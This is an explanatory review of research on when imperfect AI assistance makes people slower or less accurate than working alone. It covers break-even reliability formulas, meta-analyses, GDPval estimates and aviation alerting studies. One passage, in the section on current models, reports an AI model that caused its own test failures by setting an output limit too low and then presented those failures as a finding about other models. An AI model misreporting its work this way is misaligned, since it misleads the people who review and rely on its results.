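# When partially reliable AI assistance leaves people worse off than no assistance

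## What it means for help to leave people worse off

An AI assistant suggests, warns, drafts or answers while a person does a task, and the person decides what to do with the output. Keyboards that propose the next word, hospital software that flags risky prescriptions, dictation programs and chatbots all work this way, and all of them make mistakes. Even an assistant that is right much of the time can make its user slower or less accurate than they would be working alone, because reading, checking and correcting its output takes effort and the user misses some of its mistakes.

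*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured such a case with tasks that almost anyone can do, such as adding 27 and 56, finding the misspelt word in a sentence or naming the colour that white and black make. The researchers randomly assigned 1,001 American adults either to work alone or to send at least one message to a chatbot on the same page (OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024). On the easy versions of the tasks, people working alone took 60.2 seconds on average and people with the chatbot took 70.2. Bad answers do not explain the gap, because the researchers excluded incorrect and careless responses before comparing times. Across all the tasks, they excluded fewer responses from the chatbot group (2.3%) than from the unaided group (4.7%).

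Over easy and hard tasks together, people spent about 49 seconds writing messages to the assistant and 38 seconds reading and using its replies. Using the assistant added roughly 35 seconds to the black-and-white question. On longer tasks the chatbot saved time, and people finished a five-sentence product review 89 seconds sooner with it. The average saving over all 24 tasks was 7.5 seconds, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A separate group had predicted a saving of 55.7 seconds.

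The loss is not always ten seconds. In a companion experiment reported in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found no difference in time on easy tasks, and people reported less mental effort with the chatbot. On one logic problem, however, people with the chatbot took about 110 seconds longer, mostly because its replies were wordy and hard to follow. The model took under three seconds to answer, so a faster one would have saved almost no time.

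People can also be slower with an assistant without being worse off. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), university teaching assistants who received AI-drafted feedback on student work spent more time on feedback than those without drafts, but they also gave feedback more often and at greater length. Whether that is a loss depends on what the extra feedback is worth. A fair judgment therefore requires an unaided baseline, which is how well and how fast the same people do the same task without the assistant. The net effect is performance with the assistant minus that baseline, counting time, quality and harm together. The question is when and why the net effect of a mostly correct assistant falls below zero.

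### Three comparisons

Suppose researchers measure how well people do a task alone, how well the AI does it alone, and how well the two do it together. The joint score minus the people's own score is the net effect, and only this comparison shows whether the assistant helped its user. The joint score minus the AI's score shows whether the person added anything. The strictest test is whether the joint score beats both solo scores, which researchers call synergy.

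A pair can pass one of these tests and fail another. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and three of the tasks it describes are examples.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Against people alone | Against AI alone | Against the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
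| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs (accuracy) | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points | +9 points |
| Summarising posts (quality out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

People who had the AI's opinion on hotel reviews judged them far more accurately than people who worked unaided, though the AI alone was more accurate still. The help left people worse off only in the summarising task, where AI drafts that people had edited scored lower than summaries people wrote from scratch. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release on the meta-analysis, lists summarising social media posts among the tasks where human-AI combinations often did best, so the kind of task alone does not determine whether help leaves people better or worse off.

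The pooled figures come from 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Combinations of people and AI scored −0.23 against whichever of the two did better alone (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), +0.64 against people alone (0.53 to 0.74), and +0.30 against the AI alone (−0.03 to 0.62, which includes zero). On average, then, people did better with AI help than without it, although the statement in the paper's closing paragraph that such systems "often perform worse than humans alone or AI alone" could be misread to mean that help usually hurt the people who got it.

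Combinations could on average beat people, roughly match or beat the AI, and still lose to the better of the two because the stronger partner changes from one experiment to the next. The AI was stronger in 249 of the 370 comparisons, and there the pair beat the people by about 0.74 and fell short of the AI by about 0.53. People were stronger in the other 121, where the pair beat the people by about 0.40 and the AI by 2.20. That large margin over weak systems raises the average against AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to overrule it. This guess fits the bird and hotel results, but their data cannot test it directly.

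They also found that results differed by type of task. When people chose among options or gave a number, combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.27). When people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, combinations did slightly better (+0.19), though with only 34 effect sizes that gain could be chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Compared with people working alone, combinations did better on both kinds of task, by similar amounts (+0.65 for decisions and +0.52 for creation). The type of task therefore matters when deciding whether to pair a person with an AI or let one of them work alone, but it is little help in judging whether the person benefits.

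The +0.64 may overstate the net effect. Statistical checks pointed to publication bias in its favour, meaning that studies in which the AI helped were more likely to be published, but showed no sign of bias for the −0.23. The effects also varied enormously between experiments, so a positive average is compatible with many cases of harm. And 315 of the 370 effect sizes measured accuracy on decision tasks, so the average hardly reflects time. An assistant could raise accuracy by this much while taking more of the user's time than the accuracy is worth.

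Newer experiments on generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from the 171 effect sizes for which researchers had also tested the AI by itself, and removing eight outlying experiments reduced it to 0.20. People gained by a wide margin only where the AI was the stronger party, which matters more to someone deciding whether to use an assistant. A user who already outperforms the assistant has less to gain in return for the time spent on its output.

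Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis and argued that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. The typical study ran for one session of about 30 trials, and only ten studies told participants the right answer after each case. In studies that showed people the AI's explanations but not the right answers, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.31. In studies that showed both, the effect size was +0.30, though this estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Still, the reanalysis weakens any claim that such losses are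 inherent to working with AI, because participants in most of these experiments were new to the system they were using.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that an ideal reasoner, who weighs the AI's signal correctly and allows for its overlap with what she already knows, can never do worse with access to it, because she can give a useless signal no weight. Real users fall short of this ideal, which is one more reason to look at how people use advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*,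 describe a different failure in seven clinical case studies, where the AI's large advantage eroded people's habit of correcting it. The proof also assumes that reading the signal takes no time. When it does take time, even an ideal reasoner can end up worse off if she has to read it.

Synergy does occur. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who set stock orders with a language model's advice beat the better of the two separate arrangements by about 10%. (Both arrangements already included a conventional ordering algorithm, so the people "alone" had some help.)

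### Reliability, false alarms and rare events

So far "mostly correct" has meant a share of right answers, which is clear enough for a chatbot that answers every question. But many assistants stay silent most of the time and give a warning or suggestion only when they detect something, so each case has one of four outcomes. A hit is a warning or suggestion given when one was due, and a miss is silence when one was due. A false alarm is a warning or suggestion given when none was due. Correct silence, when none was due and none was given, is usually by far the most common outcome and the least noticed.

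Reliability is the share of all cases in which the output, including silence, is correct. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true. The two can be very far apart. Take a hospital system that screens 10,000 patients for a condition that 1% of them have, catches 90% of the real cases and correctly passes over 95% of the others:

| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has the condition | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
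| Patient does not | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct silences | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The system is right in 90 + 9,405 = 9,495 cases, a reliability of about 95%. But only 90 of its 585 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of about 15%. A nurse who answers the alerts sees more than five false ones for every true one. She has no reason to think the system is 95% reliable, because nearly all of its correct results are cases where it rightly gave no alert, and she doesn't see those. If each alert takes two minutes to check, staff spend 19.5 hours on alerts, 16.5 of them on patients without the condition.

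The imbalance arises because the condition is rare. If *p* is the share of cases that are real, *h* the share of real cases caught and *f* the share of other cases that set off a false alarm, positive predictive value is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In a clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, the same system's positive predictive value rises to 82%, making its alerts far more useful, even though its reliability falls slightly to 94%. A system that never gave an alert would be 99% reliable in the first hospital but catch no cases. A reliability figure therefore means little without the base rate and a breakdown of the errors.

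### Five costs of imperfect help

An assistant leaves people worse off when five burdens together outweigh what it contributes. Attention is the time and thought people spend wording a request, reading a suggestion or deciding whether to take it, even when the assistant is right. Interruption is what people lose when an alert or offer breaks into other work and they have to find their place again. Repair is the work of correcting or redoing an output that people have found to be wrong. Checking is the work of finding out whether an output is wrong, and people do it for good outputs as well as bad ones. Accepted errors are the mistakes nobody catches, some of them because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself.

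Raising reliability directly reduces repair work and gives people fewer errors to accept. It helps much less with attention, and it reduces checking only if people can tell that the assistant needs less scrutiny. The crossover point is the reliability at which the benefits exactly offset all five drawbacks. Some human-factors researchers have put it near 70% for automated aids, but it would probably differ between a task where a person can check an answer at a glance and one where checking means redoing the work.

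## How accurate help must be to repay its costs

Suppose a person needs *T* minutes to do a task alone. With an assistant, she always spends *m* minutes asking and waiting, and *v* minutes checking what comes back. The output is right with probability *p*, which is the assistant's reliability on tasks of this kind. When it is wrong, she spends a further *r* minutes on repair. (If the only repair is to do the whole task herself, *r* equals *T*.) Her average time with the assistant is

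*m* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*r*

and she saves time only if that comes to less than *T*. Solving for *p* gives the crossover point:

*p* > 1 − (*T* − *m* − *v*)/*r*

The top of the fraction is the time she saves when the output is right, and the bottom is the extra time she spends when it is wrong.

For example, a task might take a worker an hour alone. With AI, she spends 5 minutes asking and waiting, 15 checking the output, and another 60 redoing the task if the output is wrong. A right output therefore takes 20 minutes in total, which saves her 40, and a wrong one takes 80, which loses her 20. She breaks even if one output in three is right. If checking takes 40 minutes instead of 15, a right output saves her only 15 minutes and a wrong one loses her 45, so she needs three right outputs for every wrong one, or 75% accuracy, to break even.

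So far she has caught every error. Suppose instead that she misses a share *q* of them and that each missed error later loses her *L* minutes. A wrong output then adds (1 − *q*)*r* + *qL* minutes on average, and this sum replaces *r* in the formula. With checking back at 15 minutes, one error in five missed and 300 minutes lost for each, a wrong output adds an average of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 300 = 108 minutes, and the crossover point rises from 33% to about 63%.

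She may not notice the change, because a missed error takes no repair time on the day. If half the outputs are right, she spends an average of 44 minutes per task and seems to be saving 16. Including the time missed errors take later, which may be someone else's, the average is 74 minutes, 14 more than working alone.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated how long a missed error would have to take to fix before it cancelled the time AI saved in an experiment. Consultants worked on a business problem that the experimenters had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using GPT-4 saves time overall only if a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo, which is not much longer than the whole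 task took without AI.

### What moves the crossover point

| Case | *T* | *m* | *v* | Average cost of a wrong output | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 60 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 33% |
| Slow checking | 60 | 5 | 40 | 60 | 75% |
| Some errors missed | 60 | 5 | 15 | 108 | 63% |
| Faster worker | 30 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 67% |
| Slower worker | 120 | 5 | 15 | 120 | 17% |
| Short task | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 | above 100% |

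When a failed output means starting again, the crossover point simplifies to (*m* + *v*)/*T*, the share of the unaided time spent asking and checking. Fast workers therefore need more accurate help than slow ones. For the expert who does the job in half an hour, the 20 minutes of asking and checking take up most of the time she could save. A fast worker probably checks faster too, which narrows the gap. If the expert checks in 7.5 minutes but still needs 5 to ask and wait, her crossover point is 42%, compared with 33% for the one-hour worker.

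Results from customer support fit this. In Lijo's summary of published studies, less-skilled agents resolved about 30% more problems per hour with AI help, while the most skilled agents got little or no faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Other explanations are possible, since the skilled agents may also have already known more of what the AI suggested.

Even a perfectly accurate assistant can't save time on the short task in the table, because asking and checking take longer than doing the task. Adding 27 and 56, from the experiment by Yu and colleagues, is an example. On longer tasks, the time spent asking and checking limits how much time even a perfect assistant can save. If an hour-long task requires 20 minutes of asking and checking, it can be done at most three times as fast. Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job a tool cannot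 speed up limits the speedup of the whole.

### Experts who review AI work and redo the failures

The numbers above are invented, but *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of calculation with figures from professional work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark for which professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other experts compared AI deliverables with a professional's, without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks in the public set, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to complete one, and an expert took 109 minutes to assess a deliverable.

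In the simplest scenario, an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the review time, *H* the time the task takes a professional and *w* the win rate, meaning how often graders preferred the model's work to the human's. This is the earlier formula with *w* in place of *p* and a full redo as the repair. In another scenario she keeps asking for new drafts until one satisfies her. The table gives the unaided time divided by the time with AI, so a figure below 1 means that the expert would be slower with the model than without it.

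| Model | Win rate | Model's time only | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o produced its work fastest but was the only model that made the expert slower. One try with it raises the average task time from 404 minutes to about 464, and repeated tries raise it to about 880. In the cost estimates, GPT-4o also makes the work more expensive, while GPT-5 makes it about 1.2 times cheaper after one try.

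On these averages, the crossover point is a win rate of about 28% in both scenarios. Each try adds *M* + *R* to the total, and it takes 1/*w* tries on average to get a good draft, so repeated tries beat working alone exactly when *w* is above (*M* + *R*)/*H*. Repeated tries therefore multiply the loss from a model below the crossover point, just as they multiply the gain from a model above it.

Review accounts for nearly all of that 28%. Halving review time would save an expert using GPT-5 about 54 minutes per task, as much as raising GPT-5's win rate by 13 or 14 percentage points.

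These ratios depend on several assumptions, which do not all err in the same direction. The assumption that an expert redoes every draft that failed to win is too harsh. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only the drafts with those two ratings, GPT-5's speedup after one try would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that people improve their prompts after a failure and review faster with practice, which the formula ignores.

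Other assumptions make the estimated saving too large. The formula leaves out the time spent writing the request, and GDPval's requests are unusually complete. When the researchers cut them to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, so a user who saves time by writing a shorter request may lose it through lower reliability. The ratios also combine the average win rate with the average task time, although models won least often on the longest tasks. The work that has to be redone therefore takes longer than average, which makes the true saving smaller than the ratios suggest.

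Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also assumes perfect review and leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Raters classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, which is at most 1.8% of all its drafts. GPT-5 saves about 44 minutes per task after one try, but that saving would disappear if each catastrophic draft caused losses equivalent to about 40 working hours, beyond the redo already counted in the formula.

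Lijo replaced the assumption that a failed draft requires a full redo with a range, from no extra time to the time a full redo takes. If reviewers accept at least the drafts that won, this puts GPT-5's speedup after one try between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper figure includes only the time spent generating and reviewing drafts, so it would be the same for any equally fast model, whatever the quality of its drafts.

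### Where current models stand

Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the newer GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a win rate of 60% on GDPval by February 2026, or 74% counting ties. If generation and review took as long as they did with GPT-5, those rates would give speedups of about 1.5 and 1.8 after one try. Reliability that far above the crossover point makes a time loss unlikely on tasks like these, but nearly doubling reliability still leaves the speedup well below its ceiling of 3.56. Brand and Burnham expect people to spend a growing share of their time on planning, delegating and checking as models improve. They also warn that GDPval's tasks are tidier than office work, since each comes with all the necessary information and nothing irrelevant.

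Models look less capable when tested on an organisation's own work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, graded models on jobs its staff do regularly, using the same standards it applies to staff. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

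A score of 65% is the share of the grading criteria that an output met, not the assistant's reliability, and an output that meets two thirds of the criteria still needs fixing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the study, with slightly older models, Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. If reliability is close to zero, the assistant saves time only when *r* is below *T* − *m* − *v*. In the hour-long example, the person would have to fix a flawed draft in under 40 minutes.

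Whether flawed help is worth correcting depends more on the flaws than on the score. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a finding about those models. Changing the limit is easy, but the reviewer has to work out that the finding is an artefact and then rerun the experiment. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the study because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A chart is also quick to check, so help with it would be worthwhile even at a much lower success rate.

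### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires a value for *p*, but users seldom know it before trying the AI, and it differs greatly between kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects such as animation and architectural drawing, measures how often AI work is at least as good as the paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. This was the highest score at the time, but it was far below an older model's score on GDPval.

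The projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, so even a 15.8% success rate would save time overall if asking for help and checking the result took less than about four and a half hours per project. That holds even if every failure meant starting again.

A user saves less time when she doesn't know *p* for each task. Suppose the assistant in the hour-long example is right 90% of the time on half of her tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. If she uses it for everything, she saves 34 minutes per task on the first half and loses 14 on the second, an average saving of 10 minutes. If she could tell the halves apart and worked alone on the second, she would save an average of 17 minutes. An assistant that could estimate *p* for each task could make that choice for her by giving no answer when *p* is too low.

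People are poor at telling where AI help is reliable and where it isn't. Developers in a trial by the AI evaluator METR misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points, and the weak spots of newer models may be harder to learn. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the model's unevenness is harder to describe because it no longer consists of simple errors and invented facts.

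A user who checks every output learns *p* over time. A few dozen outputs are enough to tell a reliability of 60% from a crossover point of 33%. Learning when it is safe to stop checking takes far more evidence. In one of Lijo's examples, a missed error wastes ten hours, a caught one takes ten minutes to repair, and a person needs five minutes on average to find an error when there is one. Checking is then worthwhile whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and a user would need 352 checked drafts with no errors to be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below that.

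The formula also treats checking time and missed errors as separate numbers, but people who check for longer miss fewer errors. In Lijo's model, the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with checking time. With the costs just given, the best policy is to spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, and under one minute if 1% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A more reliable assistant therefore saves time for a worker who follows this policy, but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the assistant is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

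A worker who trusts the model too much checks too little. If she believes that 1% of drafts are wrong when the true figure is 10%, she checks for under a minute and lets through ten times as many errors. She finishes about 12 minutes sooner, but once the extra errors are counted, she is 33.5 minutes worse off per task than a worker with the right belief. Trusting the model too little also wastes time, but a mistake of the same size in that direction leaves her only about 7 minutes worse off.

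Lijo tested the prediction on a Claude model rather than on people, having it check draft financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the model checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. In a related test, almost every review covered either all nine figures or none, whereas the theory predicts that the amount of checking changes gradually. People may check unevenly in other ways that this experiment cannot show.

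Finally, the formula treats each output as either right or wrong, but a poor draft can still supply a structure, a source or an idea that shortens the repair time. If a failed draft cuts the time needed to redo the task from an hour to 45 minutes, the crossover point in the starting example falls from 33% to 11%. If it cuts that time to less than 40 minutes, help saves time even when every output is wrong. A bad draft can also take longer to fix than starting from a blank page, because the person has to understand it before undoing it. With a repair time of 80 minutes, the crossover point is 50%. People who dictate must similarly decide whether to correct a transcript or start again.

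Repaired work may also be worse than work done from scratch. In the summarising experiment, edited AI drafts scored lower than summaries people wrote themselves. The formula counts such drafts as fixed, so it leaves out this loss unless someone compares the quality of the finished work as well as the time taken.

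## Experiments that looked for one reliability threshold

The break-even formula gives a different crossover point for every task. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, tried to find a single crossover point by pooling experiments on diagnostic aids, which warn of problems such as an engine fault, a collision course or a knife in a suitcase. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon put it at 70% reliability in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007).

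Wickens and Dixon collected experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people doing the same work unaided. They included an experiment only if users could see all the information the aid had and knew that it made mistakes. They report 20 studies in their abstract, but Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, count 16 that met the conditions. Together the studies gave 35 comparisons with an unaided baseline.

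Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if the difference could be chance. They gave a few comparisons 2 or −2, where a study had tested several levels of reliability and performance also differed significantly between those levels. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability. It crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%.

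The scores don't reflect the size of an effect. A trivial benefit in a large experiment can get a 1, while a big benefit in a small experiment can get a 0 because the researchers tested too few people to rule out chance.

Rein and colleagues redid the analysis with effect sizes. They were working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wanted a minimum accuracy for Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close. They kept nine of the 16 studies and added three. Most of those they dropped had no comparable unaided condition, or reported only an average over several levels of reliability. This left 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and the line that fitted them best was

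*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

where *d* is an effect size on much the same scale as Hedges' *g*, positive when people did better with the aid. The line crosses zero at 65%. It predicts a large gain of about 1.8 from an aid that is 90% reliable and a loss of about 0.4 from one that is 60% reliable.

Reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in effects, so the 65% crossover is weak support for the earlier figure of 70%. To estimate the uncertainty in the crossover, Rein and colleagues drew a million random samples from the 34 comparisons and fitted a new line to each. The resulting 95% interval runs from 39% to 72%, so the data are compatible with a crossover at which the aid is wrong more often than right. The interval is probably too narrow, because the method treats the comparisons as independent even though one study supplied six of them.

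Other measures of accuracy predicted an aid's benefit even less well. Rein and colleagues found no dependable relation between benefit and either hit rate (the share of real events the aid caught) or positive predictive value (the share of its alarms that were correct). A higher false alarm rate seemed to go with worse results, but the trend reversed when they removed four extreme comparisons.

### Where the losses come from

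Nine of the 34 effects are negative, and all nine come from two studies by the same research group, which used similar simulated flying tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossover point to estimate, because none of the other ten found that people did worse with an aid. The same two studies also supplied every comparison in which the aid was less than 67% reliable, so a line drawn through the data cannot separate the effect of low reliability from the effect of this group's demanding set-up.

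Rein and colleagues also recorded whether people did the measured task alone or alongside others. Sorting their results this way gives a clearer pattern than sorting them by reliability:

| The measured task | Comparisons | Aid's reliability | Median effect (*d*) | Significant gains | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only task | 19 | 67–98% | +1.1 | 15 | 0 |
| The main task among several | 3 | 67–88% | +0.1 | 1 | 0 |
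| One of several, not the main one | 12 | 60–80% | −0.4 | 0 | 4 |

Reliability accounts for part of the difference, because people with several tasks also tended to have less reliable aids. But a difference remains among aids that were 67% to 80% reliable. In that range, all nine effects on people with a single task were positive, from +0.6 to +3.2, while the four effects on secondary tasks ranged from −0.3 to +1.0. People with several tasks have less attention to spare for checking alerts, which would explain the pattern, although the studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

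The contrast is sharpest between two aids of nearly equal reliability. An aid that was 67% reliable improved performance by about 3 on this scale in a visual search experiment where people had no other task. An aid that was 60% reliable worsened performance by more than 2 in a task that combined steering with reading a gauge.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes the gauge experiment. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in position while they watched a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. They had to press a key when the reading left its permitted range, which happened in half of the trials. Some students had no aid and others had a spoken alert. Two versions of the alert were each wrong in 32 of 80 trials, so both were 60% reliable, but one made only false alarms and the other only misses.

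| Aid | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| 60% reliable, misses only | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| 60% reliable, false alarms only | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

Sensitivity, or *d′*, measures how well people tell real failures from normal readings, regardless of how readily they press the key. Guessing gives 0, and a person with a *d′* of 2 who favours neither answer is right about 84% of the time when half the cases are real. Only the aid with false alarms made students significantly worse at the monitoring task than students with no aid. Each group had only about eight people, so the smaller loss from misses could also be real.

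The students did worse at the task the alerts were meant to help with. Rein and colleagues list these results under tasks that were not the main one, but the instructions gave both tasks equal priority. Students with the two unreliable aids, taken together, also steered worse than students without an aid.

The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so a student could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert came. The steering results suggest that students kept looking at the gauge anyway, which took attention from steering even when the aid was silent. They also took longer to respond to alerts, including true ones, probably because they were double-checking them. This slowing after many false alarms is known as the cry-wolf effect. Students still went along with 35% of the false alerts.

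False alarms may not always be the worse kind of error. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots who steered while watching for aircraft on a collision course. The alerts were 75% reliable in both experiments. In one, 80 cases included 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and in the other, there were 16 false alarms and 4 misses. Pilots judged conflicts more accurately and steered better in the experiment with more false alarms, though they still had only half as many false alarms as the students with the gauge.

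An aid's misses can harm performance on a task other than the one it supports. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone. When the aid was 60% reliable and prone to misses, they looked at the ground less, presumably because they were checking for faults the aid might have missed. An experiment that measured only how well they caught faults would not detect this loss of attention to the ground.

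### Using poor aids and neglecting good ones

An ideal reasoner would give a bad aid little or no weight, so losses in accuracy must come partly from how people use it. Wickens and Colcombe, summarising earlier research, write that people rely less on an aid as it gets worse, but that below about 75% reliability they may keep relying on it even when they would do better to ignore it.

People adjust to an aid's reliability to some extent. In a meta-analysis from *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that people more often follow alerts without checking when more of the alerts are true, and more often check for themselves when the aid is worse. Checking protects them from errors, but it also means the worst aids take up the most time.

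The opposite mistake is underusing a good aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, had people make yes-or-no judgments either unaided or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's judgments, but people with the 96% aid fell furthest short of what they could have achieved. Participants tended to give every aid too little weight, which mattered little when the aid was barely better than guessing but wasted help from one that was almost always right.

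The table shows how often a person would be right if she gave the aid the weight it deserves, and if she treated it as more or less accurate than it is. The calculation assumes that half the cases are real, that she is right 84.1% of the time when working alone, that the aid errs equally often on real and unreal cases, and that its errors are independent of hers.

| Aid's true reliability | Right weight | Treated as 60% reliable | Treated as 90% reliable |
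|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 77.4% |
| 85% | 90.7% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| 96% | 96.6% | 88.2% | 96.1% |

An aid that is 60% reliable can add at most half a percentage point to her accuracy, so almost any time or attention it takes outweighs the gain. If she trusts it as though it were 90% reliable, her accuracy falls by nearly seven points. If she underrates the 96% aid, her accuracy is more than eight points lower than if she used it well, but still higher than if she worked alone. Trusting a poor aid too much can therefore leave her worse off than having no aid.

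In this example, a person who treats every aid as 90% reliable breaks even when the aid's true reliability is 73%. If she treats every aid as 80% reliable, she breaks even at 66%. We would therefore expect a threshold near 70% if people gave poor aids the trust that decent ones deserve. Better information about an aid could then lower the threshold without any change to the aid. Misplaced trust may not have caused the losses in the flying experiments, though, where divided attention is at least as likely an explanation.

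### Design and shared errors

The way an aid presents its advice can also change the result. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. One version of the aid labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe". Another also used "Warning" and "Possible safe" when it was less certain.

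At 90% reliability, students did significantly worse with four labels than with two. With four labels, their average *d′* was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone, so they would have done better by copying its verdicts. Zhou suggests that when the aid is nearly always right, the extra labels add little information and give users more chances to get confused. At 70% and 80% reliability, the number of labels made no significant difference. Each level of reliability had only six students, so the result needs to be replicated before it is used to design scanners.

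The experiment had no unaided group, so it cannot show the reliability below which the aid made students perform worse. Zhou estimates the students' unaided *d′* at roughly 2. With two labels, their *d′* was about 1.8 at 70% reliability and 2.4 at 80%, which would place the threshold between 70% and 80%. But that range depends on the unaided *d′*, which Zhou did not measure directly. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid.

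The harm an aid does when it fails also depends on how much of the job it takes over, so two aids that fail equally often can do very different amounts of harm. Some aids only display or interpret information, while others recommend an action or carry it out. Across 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, more automation generally meant better performance while the system worked and worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown. Both tendencies were stronger in the experiments where the aid went from informing people to choosing actions for them. People who have been choosing the actions themselves are probably better prepared to continue alone.

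Reliability also doesn't measure whether the aid makes the same mistakes as its user. Suppose both are right in 80% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, the aid is right and the user wrong in 16% of all cases, and she could avoid those errors by following the aid. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, that share falls to 8%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is zero, and the aid can't correct any of her errors, only falsely reassure her about them.

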